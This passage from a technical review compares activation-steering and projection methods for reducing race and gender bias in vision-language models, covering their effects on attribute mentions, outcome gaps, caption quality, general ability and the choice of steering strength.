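| DA-COCO, gender | 617 → 537 | 2,689 → 2,269 | 607 → 329 | 3,396 → 3,589 |

Race mentions fell in all twelve comparisons, by 14 to 95%. Mentions of body type fell by more than half every time. Age mentions fell by 45 to 70%, except for Llama on SocialCounterfactuals, where both counts rose slightly.

It is much more certain that the removal reduces bias than by how much. For race mentions by LLaVA on DA-COCO, the second paper's figures amount to reductions of 27% when measured with word pairs and 79% when measured with GPT-4o, compared with 65% and 57% in the first paper. The model, image set and basic method were the same in both papers, but the team had changed the images it used to find the direction to remove, and perhaps also the layer and the list of word pairs.

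On FACET, PAR removed 92 race-related word pairs per 1,000 replies from LLaVA's text, while GPT-4o counted only 20 fewer mentions of race. If GPT-4o's count is right, most of the removed word pairs were not about anyone's race, which suggests that the race direction also suppresses colour words. The first paper also hints at this, because when the team asked LLaVA for five keywords about a person, the edit lowered the probability of "coat" more than that of any other word except "Black" and "Asian".

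PAR works least reliably on gender. Three of the twelve gender counts rose, and in each case the count from the other method fell. For Llama on FACET, the word-pair count fell by 64% while GPT-4o's count rose by 29%. That could happen if the edited model wrote "he" where it used to write "the man", since GPT-4o counts both. Reply length could also contribute, because both counts are per reply and a longer reply has room for more pronouns.

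PAR's gender direction may also be a poor match for how gender usually enters a text. It comes from direct questions about gender, so it probably reflects that the model is about to answer "male" or "female". The model may use other directions to choose a pronoun in the middle of a story.

PARzero, which estimates its direction from the user's own image, has a much weaker effect. For Llama, 15 of 18 counts fell, by as much as 43%, which fits Ratzlaff and colleagues' claim that PARzero improves on the unmodified model in nearly all conditions. For LLaVA, only 10 of 18 fell, and half of the changes were smaller than 3%. Its race mentions per 1,000 replies on SocialCounterfactuals fell from 790 to 784 when counted by word pairs, but rose from 235 to 257 when counted by GPT-4o. The paper gives no margins of error for these rates. If the number of mentions per reply has a standard deviation of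 about one, a rate based on 10,000 replies has a standard error of about 10 per 1,000, so the drop from 790 to 784 is indistinguishable from no change.

In the published examples of PARzero's output, a reply can lose one attribute and keep a closely related one. In one example, unmodified LLaVA described a man with a sledgehammer as black and "likely living in a developing country". The edited reply dropped that guess, which is an improvement, but still described him as a man with dark skin, working in a workshop. In another, the edit removed the word "elderly" and a guess that a woman lived in an old age home, but the new reply called her a native of India.

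### Negative replies about different races

Ratzlaff and colleagues report only one outcome gap by race, the difference in negative sentiment. The table shows how much the number of negative replies per 1,000 varied between races in SocialCounterfactuals.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, variance | LLaVA-1.5, range | Llama-3.2, variance | Llama-3.2, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 20 | 197.9 | 41 |
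| PAR | 41.6 | 14 | 169.2 | 29 |
| PARzero | 16.4 | 11 | 309.9 | 49 |

The range is the difference in negative replies between the race with the most and the race with the fewest. PAR narrowed it by about 30% in both models. The team takes this as a sign that steering reduces bias beyond mentions of protected attributes.

PARzero's results make it doubtful that removing race evened out the sentiment, because race mentions and sentiment variance did not fall together. PARzero hardly changed how often LLaVA mentioned race, yet it produced the largest drop in variance. In Llama, it reduced race mentions, but the variance rose by more than half.

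Chance could account for much of the pattern. If 5% of replies were negative and 10,000 replies were divided evenly among six races, sampling alone would give a variance of about 28, half of what unmodified LLaVA shows. With only six groups, one variance must be at least five times another for a standard test to find the difference significant at the 5% level. The largest difference from an unmodified model in the table is a factor of three and a half.

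### Outcome gaps after GGSS

Sun and colleagues tested outcome gaps more directly, with multiple-choice questions. In the table below, the salary column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between races, in thousandths. The income score is 0 when the model favours no race in choosing which version of a person earns more. Each average covers only the tasks on which the unmodified model showed a gap.

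| Model | Salary and education | Income comparison | Nurse/doctor gap (points) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 25.8 → 16.9 | 0.243 → 0.096 | 42.5 → 12.5 | −55% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 8.7 → 1.4 | 0 → 0 | 60 → 2.5 | −90% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 8.5 | 0 → 0 | 62.5 → 5 | −80% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.7 → 5.1 | 0.368 → 0.154 | 40 → 17.5 | −60% |

These effects are large and cover both race and gender. The team checked them with permutation tests, which measure how often randomly swapping the edited and unedited results would produce a difference this large. The reductions were statistically significant for every model except LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (p = 0.068), whose nurse/doctor result was still significant when tested separately.

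In a smaller test, Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL and Pixtral ten short biographies with the images and asked for a salary. The gender gap in salary fell from 88,000 to 55,000 in Qwen3-VL and from 144,000 to 33,000 in Pixtral. They treat this only as supporting evidence because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

A low gap score does not by itself show that a method has removed bias. Sun and colleagues tested an adaptation of BendVLM for comparison. On Pixtral, it brought both the income score and the nurse/doctor gap to exactly 0, but it also made the model get nearly everything wrong on a general test. GGSS leaves general ability intact, but the two LLaVA models may still have reached gaps of 2.5 and 5 points by choosing one occupation for nearly every picture.

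### Results on held-out people

Sun and colleagues chose each strength using the same questions on which they report the results, so they may overstate how much GGSS reduces bias. In their split-half check, which measures the change only on people whose data weren't used to choose the strength, the reductions were smaller for three of the four models.

| Model | Main test | Held-out halves |
|---|---|---|
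| Pixtral-12B | −55% | −27%, −34% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | −90% | −51%, −50% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | −80% | −78%, −94% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −60% | −34%, −41% |

Bias fell in every half, but the mean reduction over the four models dropped from 71% to 51%. The choice of strength explains little of this difference. For Qwen3-VL, both halves led to the same strength as in the main test, 1.5, but the reductions were still much smaller.

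A more likely cause is that each half contains fewer images, which raises the score a fair model gets by chance. For the nurse/doctor gap, that score is about 9 points with 40 images per gender and 13 with 20. No edit can remove this chance score, so the reduction looks smaller in a smaller test. The main figures may be more accurate than the held-out ones, but the difference between them shows how imprecise both are.

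### How close simpler methods come

Among the methods that Sun and colleagues took from earlier work for their main comparison, GGSS had the lowest average bias on all four models. Some methods that are simpler or were added later come close, and a few beat it on individual models. Those in the next table all edit the same layer, each at its own best strength.

| Method | Pixtral-12B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | Qwen3-VL-4B | Mean |
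|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGSS | −55% | −90% | −80% | −60% | −71% |
| Projection that keeps token length, no gate | −57% | −90% | −75% | −53% | −69% |
| Plain projection | −30% | −41% | −65% | −60% | −49% |
| INLP, keeping token length | −31% | −86% | −78% | −49% | −61% |
| LEACE, keeping token length | −71% | −45% | −52% | −26% | −48% |
| LEACE's subspace inside GGSS | −72% | −84% | −67% | −31% | −63% |

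The gate and the gradual rotation add only two points to the mean, which fits the finding that the gate edits most tokens almost fully. Plain projection averages 20 points less than the version that keeps each token's length, but the difference is statistically clear only on Pixtral. On Qwen3-VL, plain projection did as well as GGSS.

LEACE gives the best result on Pixtral and the worst on Qwen3-VL, so an operator who relies on another model's results could easily pick the wrong method. Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. On one salary test with Qwen3-VL, a gated subtraction that restored each token's length left a divergence of 1.5, compared with 2.4 for GGSS, but a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in four.

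The method that classifies each person and subtracts the group's average shift did much worse. Four versions of it ranged from increasing average bias by 1% to reducing it by 45%, and nearly all changed the nurse/doctor gap by at most one image.

Sun and colleagues did not include PAR in their comparison or measure how often models mention an attribute in open-ended replies. So PAR's effect on salary answers and GGSS's effect on these mentions are unknown.

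### A projection that barely changed anything

Xiao and colleagues tested GenProj, a method that should resemble GGSS, and found almost no effect. GenProj deletes the part of the visual representation that lies in a gender subspace, which they identified using 1,000 photographs per gender from public face and image datasets. They did the same for race with four groups. Lower scores are better in every row of the table.

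| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenderBias-VL, gender bias (%) | 23.24 → 22.38 | 15.70 → 15.45 | 16.21 → 16.04 |
| ModSCAN, race and occupations | 5.52 → 5.41 | 5.26 → 5.02 | 3.54 → 4.00 |
| ModSCAN, race and descriptors | 6.38 → 6.32 | 6.48 → 6.43 | 6.38 → 6.27 |
| ModSCAN, race and persona traits | 5.98 → 5.83 | 4.48 → 4.31 | 3.58 → 3.67 |
| VisBias, stereotyped words (thousandths) | 9.34 → 9.68 | 11.68 → 11.33 | 9.28 → 9.05 |
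| VisBias, gap in positive sentiment (%) | 1.74 → 1.03 | 2.40 → 2.05 | 1.66 → 1.45 |

On GenderBias-VL, the removal took away 1 to 4% of the original bias. On one of the most biased questions, where LLaVA chooses between "CEO" and "executive secretary", the score fell from 37.1 to 36.6. Averaged over the nine ModSCAN results, the change was practically zero. Only the sentiment gap in free descriptions narrowed noticeably, by 13 to 41%.

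Xiao and colleagues seem to have tested the rival method, GenProj, fairly, since it comes from an earlier paper with the same lead author and they followed its original settings. The race comparison is more doubtful because they extended GenProj by subtracting the projections for different racial groups one after another, which works properly only if those subspaces are perpendicular. This doesn't explain the gender results.

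### Adding a vector instead of removing one

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two widely used steering methods that add a vector to the activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between the mean activations of two groups of examples and adds it to the residual stream. Inference-time intervention (ITI) makes a similar change inside selected attention heads. For both methods, they contrasted examples that follow an occupational stereotype with examples that go against it.

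Each test image showed a man and a woman with the same occupation. The model had to pick which of them was the doctor, for instance, or which one the user should hire. A fair model would pick the man and the woman equally often. The table gives Per-Occupation Bias on SocialCounterfactuals, in per cent, at the removal strength that gave the lowest bias while the model still worked.

| Model | Identify: none | CAA | ITI | Hire: none | CAA | ITI |
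|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 23.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 43.0 | 29.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 36.7 | 65.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 12.7 |

The paper compares each method with the unmodified model 15 times, including on the GenderBias-VL identification task. CAA raised bias in nine of those comparisons and ITI in seven, but many of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise. Among changes larger than two standard errors, CAA made bias worse five times and better once, while ITI made it better five times and worse once. The paper's general conclusion that existing steering methods are ineffective against bias in multimodal models therefore fits CAA better than ITI.

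In the hiring task, CAA reduced Gemma-3-4B's Stereotype Gap from 13.5% to 0.1% but raised its Per-Occupation Bias from 28.8% to 43.0%. The Stereotype Gap lets opposite errors cancel out, so both changes would occur if the added vector pushed the model towards the same gender for every job.

Both methods did somewhat better in text-only models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked three of them, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to. Bias fell in all six comparisons, by less than ten points in five of them and from 60.4 to 34.1% for CAA on Qwen2.5-3B. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks also report that editing the internal representations of text-only models made their hiring decisions fairer. Text may be an easier setting, because the attribute reaches the model through a few words,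 such as a name or a pronoun, while an image spreads it over many tokens together with clothes, hair and background.

### Why the results disagree

The CAA and ITI results are the easiest to reconcile with those of GGSS. If $h_m$ and $h_w$ are the activations for a man and a woman, adding the same vector $b$ to both gives

$$(h_m + b) - (h_w + b) = h_m - h_w.$$

The failures of CAA and ITI are weak evidence against removal. Both methods add the same vector to the representations of two different people, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, whereas ablation removes part of it. Adding a vector can still change the model's answers, because later layers may respond differently to the same difference. The contrast that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used may also contain little about gender, since the stereotypical choice is a man for some occupations and a woman for others, and these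 partly cancel in the average.

GenProj's small reduction in bias is harder to explain, because GenProj does remove a subspace. In tests on Qwen3-VL models, it lowered gender bias on GenderBias-VL by 2%, while GGSS lowered the nurse/doctor gap by 56%.

GGSS may remove more bias because it estimates the gender direction better. It uses edited versions of the same photograph, while GenProj uses photographs of different people, in which gender is correlated with clothing, age and setting. A direction learned from such photographs may miss part of what the model uses. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference, since both methods edit visual features before the language model combines them with the question. GGSS deletes only one direction for gender, so its advantage doesn't come from deleting more of them.

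GGSS also had an advantage in its gender test. The nurse and doctor pictures come from the same collection of edited photographs as the pictures of cooks, lawyers and teachers used to find its gender direction. No person appears in both groups, but the editing process is the same, so a direction that partly captures traces of editing would still work well on the test. GenderBias-VL uses generated images, in which gender may show in clothes and hair as well as in the face. GGSS had no such advantage for race. The salary and income questions used SocialCounterfactuals images, which are unrelated to the photographs used to build the subspace, and the gaps still fell by 35 to 84%.

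The strength of the removal probably matters too. GenProj removes its subspace once, in full, which corresponds to a strength of 1. On Qwen3-VL, GGSS went past full removal with a strength of 1.5, and the nurse/doctor gap barely narrowed at 0.5. GenProj might have had more effect if Xiao and colleagues had tried strengths above 1, although that would not normally be called removal.

The two tests also score answers differently, so similar changes inside a model can produce very different scores. The nurse/doctor test counts only the most likely answer, while GenderBias-VL compares probabilities. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 60% for every woman and 45% for every man, with "doctor" as the only alternative. It answers "nurse" for all the women and none of the men, a gap of 100 points. If an edit raises the men's figure to 52%, the model answers "nurse" for everyone and the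 gap vanishes, but the difference in probability only shrinks from 15 to 8 points. Sun and colleagues' test would record a reduction of 100%, and a probability score would record 47%. Even allowing for a discrepancy that large, GenProj's 1 to 4% looks very weak.

Tuning on the test questions explains the least of the difference in results. GGSS still reduced bias by 27 to 94% on held-out people, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave CAA and ITI the same benefit by choosing the strength with the lowest bias. But in all three comparisons, the team that ran the test also developed the best method overall, and most of the competing methods had to be adapted from other kinds of models. Running GGSS on GenderBias-VL with Qwen3-VL, and GenProj on the nurse/doctor pictures, would show whether the difference comes from the methods or the tests. Until then, an operator who wants smaller outcome gaps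 can't assume that a reduction measured on one set of questions will carry over to another.

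## What the removal does to language quality and task performance

Most published checks find that the edit does little damage to a model's ability to describe pictures or answer questions, but they cover few models and often measure only part of what a user would notice. The largest loss is in the model's ability to report the attribute, which the edit is designed to weaken. At high strength, the model may be unable to report it even when asked.

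### Caption accuracy

Ratzlaff and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe images in as much detail as possible, first with the model unedited and then with PAR removing the race direction. GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether each description matched its image.

| Images | Number | Match, unedited | Match, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals | about 3,000 | 70.53% | 71.77% |
| DA-COCO | about 5,900 | 64.47% | 64.33% |

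Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If we treat the edited and unedited runs as independent samples, the margin of error is about 2.3 points for the synthetic images and 1.7 for the photographs. A loss of more than about 2 points is therefore unlikely.

This test covers only one model and one attribute. It probably also used an older version of the edit, because Ratzlaff and colleagues had already published the same four percentages in their first paper, which used different images to find the direction. Neither paper reports this test for PARzero, Llama-3.2 or any attribute besides race.

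A yes/no verdict also leaves out much about a description's quality. On reading the results, the team found that GPT-4o answered "no" if a description contained details that were not in the image, so the verdict penalises invented details but not omissions. "A nurse in blue scrubs checks a monitor" and "a person stands in a room" could both match the same photograph, though the second is far less useful. An edit that made descriptions vaguer could even raise the score, as could one that removed wrong guesses about race. About a third of the unedited descriptions already failed, and the score would not reflect further errors in those.

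### What replies leave out

Counting how often a reply names the person's occupation catches omissions better. Ratzlaff and colleagues did this for their open-ended prompts, accepting only exact matches with the dataset's label. The table gives the percentage change from the unedited model.

| Images, attribute removed | LLaVA-1.5, PAR | LLaVA-1.5, PARzero | Llama-3.2, PAR | Llama-3.2, PARzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
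| SocialCounterfactuals, race | −30 | 0 | −8 | +3 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, age | −19 | 0 | −5 | −4 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, gender | −17 | −6 | −15 | 0 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, body type | −13 | +2 | −3 | +9 |
| FACET, race | −18 | −4 | +4 | −8 |
| FACET, gender | −5 | 0 | +39 | +7 |
| FACET, age | −3 | −1 | +42 | −10 |

PAR made LLaVA name the occupation less often in all seven settings. One likely reason is that PAR finds its direction by contrasting short questions about a person with ordinary prompts. The direction may therefore partly encode describing people in general, and deleting it would suppress "nurse" along with "Black". The first paper's keyword test fits this explanation. When Ratzlaff and colleagues removed the race direction in that test, "professional" and "hair" lost more than half as much probability as "Black" did.

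The 42% rise for Llama is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the underlying rates. A rise from 2% of replies to 2.8% would be about the same relative increase as one from 40% to 57%. Exact matching makes the rise harder to interpret, since switching from "police officer" to "lawman" adds a match but no new content. The team's settings list no end-of-text token for Llama, so its replies may have run on to the 256-token limit, leaving room for text that has little to do with the picture.

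PAR seems to change what LLaVA mentions more than what it can identify. When the team asked directly for the occupation of people in FACET photographs, PAR made almost no difference. They scored each reply by the highest similarity between any of its words and the label, using fixed word vectors. LLaVA scored 0.474 unedited and 0.475 to 0.479 with PAR. Llama scored 0.504 unedited, 0.507 to 0.518 with PAR, and 0.464 to 0.469 with PARzero. The paper concludes that its methods do not degrade performance, but PARzero lowered Llama's score by 7 to 8%. The measure is also lenient, because a related word such as "worker" can earn a fairly high score and a longer reply has more chances to include one.

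When the model leaves out an occupation, some users effectively lose that information. A blind person who asks for a description, for example, may have no reason to ask about the job.

The edit can also change other details. In one published example, unedited LLaVA described a man on a boat in a white shirt, while the PARzero version described a person in a black tank top. At least one of these descriptions is wrong, but the edit may not have impaired the model's ability to recognize the shirt. The replies are randomly sampled, and a slight change in the probability of an early word can change the rest of the text, even with the same random seed. A fair test would check whether an edited and an unedited reply differ more than two unedited replies from different seeds do. Ratzlaff and colleagues generated three replies per image and prompt, so their data should allow this comparison, but they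 do not report it.

### Word probabilities and fluency

The same paper lists the words whose average probability changed most when the team removed age information, measured on 100 samples from FACET. With PAR, Llama became more likely to write "I", "'m" and "my", and less likely to write "a", "image", "white" and "wearing". LLaVA also shifted towards "I" and "am". The edit seems to have moved both models from describing a picture towards speaking in the first person, which is appropriate for only one of the five prompts.

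None of the listed words is about age, except perhaps "man". Age words are rare, so even a large change in their probability would barely affect an average over all the text. Still, the lists don't support the paper's claim that the edit suppresses words related to the protected attribute. The keyword test in the first paper is better evidence, since "Black" and "Asian" fell more than any other word.

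The second paper's abstract says that the edits maintain fluency, but neither paper measures it directly. The usual automatic measure is *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Awkward text usually scores higher than natural text. Repetitive text can score very low, however, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times, so a test of fluency should count repeated phrases too.

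Work on text-only models shows what a direct test could look like. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports perplexity for six steered models. Three native speakers of the dialect also compared 200 pairs of edited and unedited continuations without knowing which was which. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also tracks reply length. When one method steered a model strongly towards compassion, replies grew from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. Such a change would also distort any count of mentions per reply.

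Chand, Baca and Ferrara (*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, 2025) tested almost the same subtraction as PAR, at full strength, on ten text models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied it either at the second-to-last layer or at the last five layers. Their language score is the share of test items on which a model assigns a higher probability to a sensible continuation than to an irrelevant one. For instance, after "My neighbor is Hispanic", a sentence about the neighbour should be more likely than "Dogs have funny tails".

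The language score fell in seven of the ten models, and generally by more in the smaller ones. These scores are averages over the two subtractions, a debiasing prompt and a method that edits weights, so they do not isolate the effect of subtraction. A model can also rank sentences correctly and still write badly. The result is a reason to measure language quality in small multimodal models, but it does not show how much quality they would lose.

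### General ability

Sun and colleagues tested general ability more thoroughly. They ran all four of their models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, each at the strength used for its main bias results.

| Model | Unedited | GGSS, race | GGSS, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 53.6% | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 37.3% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |
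| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.5% | 61.6% | 62.1% |

No score moved by more than 0.6 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for the changes all lie within 1.9 points of zero. Large losses are therefore very unlikely, although a one-point loss would be easy to miss. The test is less sensitive for the two LLaVA models because they score only 12 to 14 points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options.

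MMStar also includes maths and science questions, which have little to do with people. Editing visual tokens seems most likely to harm fine-grained perception, one of the benchmark's six categories. When GGSS removed race, the score in that category fell from 44.0% to 41.6% for Pixtral and rose from 32.8% to 38.0% for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna. With only 250 questions per category, both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

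On MME, a second benchmark, Sun and colleagues tested only Qwen3-VL. Its perception score fell from 1,693.9 to 1,685.6 and its reasoning score from 631.1 to 617.1, which are drops of 0.5% and 2.2%. (The paper prints 0.4% and 1.8%, apparently dividing by the highest possible scores.)

With the sparse-autoencoder method of An and colleagues, performance can drop suddenly as the intervention gets stronger, so tests at only the weaker settings would miss the damage. LLaVA-1.5's MME score rose to a peak of 1,496 at a strength of 0.4, then fell to 1,360 at 0.8. At full strength, it was a fifth lower than the unmodified model's score.

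### Why some edits break the model

Plain projection damages Pixtral far more than GGSS does, and a few methods leave it unable to answer at all. The table gives Pixtral's MMStar scores for several edits that Sun and colleagues compared, each at the strength that minimised average bias.

| Edit | Keeps token length | Strength | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 53.6% | 53.6% |
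| GGSS | Yes | 0.75 | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| Projection | No | 0.5 | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Projection | Yes | 0.75 | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Projection, shifts computed per token position | No | 0.75 | 42.0% | 22.1% |
| Projection, shifts computed per token position | Yes | 1.0 | 50.1% | 50.9% |
| INLP | No | 1.0 | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| INLP | Yes | 1.0 | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| BendVLM | Yes | 0.25 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

Plain projection lowered Pixtral's scores by 6 to 7 points even at half strength, while the other three models lost at most 2.3. Sun and colleagues conclude that preserving the length of each token's vector matters more in larger models. The two pairs of projection results support this conclusion, but the INLP pair is evidence against it, and BendVLM failed completely even though it preserved the length.

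The two projections in each pair differ in more than whether they keep length, so they may delete different directions. The version that keeps length scales every image vector to length 1 before finding directions, whereas the plain version uses the raw vectors, in which large activations count for more. Keeping the length takes little compute and often helps, but it does not always keep replies readable. In a separate test on Pixtral at full strength, the team restored the length after a gated subtraction, and 72 of 80 replies were still unreadable.

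Experiments on text models separate these factors better. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that two safeguards, restoring the vector's length and limiting its component along the steering direction, cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The experiment used both safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from restoring the length.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* turned activations strongly towards a concept, then varied their length while keeping the new direction fixed. Perplexity was lowest when the vectors were 20% longer than their original length, and modest increases in length reduced it by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the intended effect.

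This probably matters less for GGSS, which turns activations by much smaller angles. The strongest setting in that experiment left activations 45 degrees from the concept direction, so an activation that started roughly at a right angle to that direction had to turn by about 45 degrees. When GGSS fully removes race on Qwen3-VL, it turns a typical visual token by about 11 degrees.

BendVLM's scores of 5 to 7% are far below random guessing, which is a sign of a broken model, because most of its replies must have been unreadable to the scoring software. On LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, the same edit produced no readable answers to the nurse/doctor question. BendVLM still got perfect scores on two of the bias tests run on Pixtral, so researchers using such tests should report the number of unreadable replies next to the gap.

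### Losing the targeted attribute

Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to name the perceived race and gender of people in held-out photographs. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 80 images.

For race, the first half-unit of strength produced about 85% of the total reduction in the salary gap and added only about three wrong answers. Raising the strength to 1.5 produced the remaining 15% and lowered accuracy by another 56 points, to 20%. That is chance level for five categories, and also what a model would score if it named the same race for everyone.

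The trade-off was worse for gender. At a removal strength of 0.5, the nurse/doctor gap narrowed slightly, but that change probably comes from a single picture. At 1.5 the gap did shrink, but the model identified gender no better than chance. The published results omit the strengths in between, where a usable compromise might exist.

Sun and colleagues describe GGSS as debiasing rather than blanket removal. That fits the race edit at half strength, but Qwen3-VL's main results use a strength of 1.5, where the model can no longer report either attribute when asked. The team acknowledges that a strong edit can amount to removing the attribute. They do not report how well the other three models still recognise it, so it is unclear how much recognition, if any, those models lost as their gaps shrank.

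### Effects on other attributes

The paper also claims that removing one attribute leaves recognition of the other intact on all four models. Its own results contain an exception.

| Model | Gender named correctly, before and after removing race | Race named correctly, before and after removing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 88.7% → 88.7% | 70.0% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 97.5% → 96.3% | 80.0% → 82.5% |
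| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 93.8% → 81.2% | 66.2% → 66.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 98.8% → 100% | 72.5% → 72.5% |

Removing race information from LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna tripled its mistakes about gender, from 5 to 15 in 80 images. An increase that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time in a single comparison, but this was one of eight comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. A hospital that wanted to remove race information from this model and use it to record patients' sex would need to investigate the increase first. The team did not test recognition of age, body type or skin tone.

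Other studies have found some evidence that removing one attribute affects others. An and colleagues switched off the age units in CLIP's image encoder at full strength. Compared with switching off random units, this made the gender mix of image-search results slightly more even (a skew of 9.2 instead of 10.6) but the racial mix less even (63.0 instead of 57.6). They found that 40% of the age units were also skewed towards one gender. Chand and colleagues tested four methods on text models. In 31.5% of their tests on attributes that the edit had not targeted, a score combining bias and language ability became significantly worse.

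Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that the angle between two attribute directions predicts these effects poorly. They steered three text models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 66 others. Between a third and a half of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, and the similarity of the two directions explained at most 23% of the variation.

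Side effects can also depend on which behaviour is steered. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness, it disclosed uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two directions is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict both effects. They added vectors instead of removing them, so their rates may not apply to ablation. But LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna showed a similar asymmetry under removal, where removing race hurt its recognition of gender but removing gender left its recognition of race unchanged.

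### Tests and stopping rules for choosing the strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the current practice for choosing steering strength as ad hoc tuning. Sun and colleagues chose the strength with the lowest average bias. That rule is clear, but it doesn't account for losses in language quality or task performance, and for Qwen3-VL it selected the highest strength they tried. A safer approach is to set limits on those losses, then reduce bias as far as the limits allow. The limits below are only examples, since the acceptable loss depends on the use.

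| Check | How to test it | Stop raising the strength when |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | Count replies that the scoring software cannot interpret | They exceed the unedited model's by 1 point |
| Fluency | Perplexity under a separate language model, repetition, length, and about 200 blind comparisons by people | People clearly prefer the unedited replies |
| Content | Occupations, clothes and objects named in descriptions | Replies change more than they do between two unedited runs |
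| General ability | At least 1,500 questions, many of them about people | The confidence interval includes a loss of 2 points |
| Targeted attribute, if the job needs it | Ask the model to name it | Accuracy falls by 5 points |
| Other attributes | Ask about each one, including age and skin tone | Accuracy falls by 5 points |

For general ability, the limit should apply to the whole confidence interval, because a small test can fail to find a significant loss simply by being small. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the unedited model answers correctly, $c$ the number that only the edited model answers correctly, and $n$ the total. When the difference is small, the change in accuracy and its 95% margin of error are about

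$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose $n = 1{,}500$, $b = 45$ and $c = 39$, which would roughly match Pixtral's published result for race. The change is −0.4 points with a margin of 1.2 points, so the true change could plausibly be between −1.6 and +0.8 points. This result meets a 2-point limit but not a 1-point limit. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

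With the limits in place, the search is simple:

1. Raise the strength from 0 in small steps, separately for each attribute, and run every check at each step.
2. Stop at the first step that breaks a limit.
3. Among the strengths that pass, choose the lowest one that reduces bias by the amount required.
4. Repeat all the checks at that strength on new people and images.

Based on the published figures for Qwen3-VL, a strength of 0.5 would stay within the 5-point limit for naming race and cut the salary gap by 55%. An operator would still need to confirm this on several hundred images, because 5 points is only four pictures out of 80. For gender, neither published strength would work, so the operator would have to test strengths between the two.

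## What the model still knows after the removal

At the highest GGSS strength tested, Qwen3-VL identified people's race no better than chance. Its edited activations may still contain information about race that the model can't report. The later layers were trained on unedited activations, but a new classifier trained on the edited ones can learn whatever pattern is left.

### What a linear removal guarantees

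The main theorem of *LEACE* is that a linear classifier can learn nothing about an attribute if and only if every group has the same mean activation. Learning nothing means that the classifier's expected loss is no lower than that of a constant guess, such as "60% likely to be a woman" for everyone when 60% of the people are women.

One half of the proof is short. A linear classifier gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$, so its average score over a group $z$ is the score of that group's mean activation, $\mu_z$. The usual training losses are convex, which means that the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score:

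$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot h + b,\; z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(w \cdot \mu_z + b,\; z)\big].$$

If all groups have the same mean, the right-hand side uses one score for everybody, so the classifier cannot beat a constant guess.

The theorem is about loss, so it does not rule out an accurate linear classifier. Suppose 90% of women have the value 0.1 on some axis and 10% have −0.9, while men have the same values with the signs reversed. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank people better than chance when the means are equal.

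The guarantee also covers only the groups whose mean activations the edit equalises. PAR equalises the means for race questions and ordinary prompts, which stops a linear classifier at that layer from detecting whether someone has asked about race. It can leave the means for different demographic groups as far apart as before.

GGSS comes closer, because it estimates its directions from differences between races. But its gate leaves part of the signal in some tokens, and a strength of 1.5 reverses the signal in others. A probe trained after the edit could learn to predict race from the reversed signal, even though the model can no longer name race.

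### What equal means leave behind

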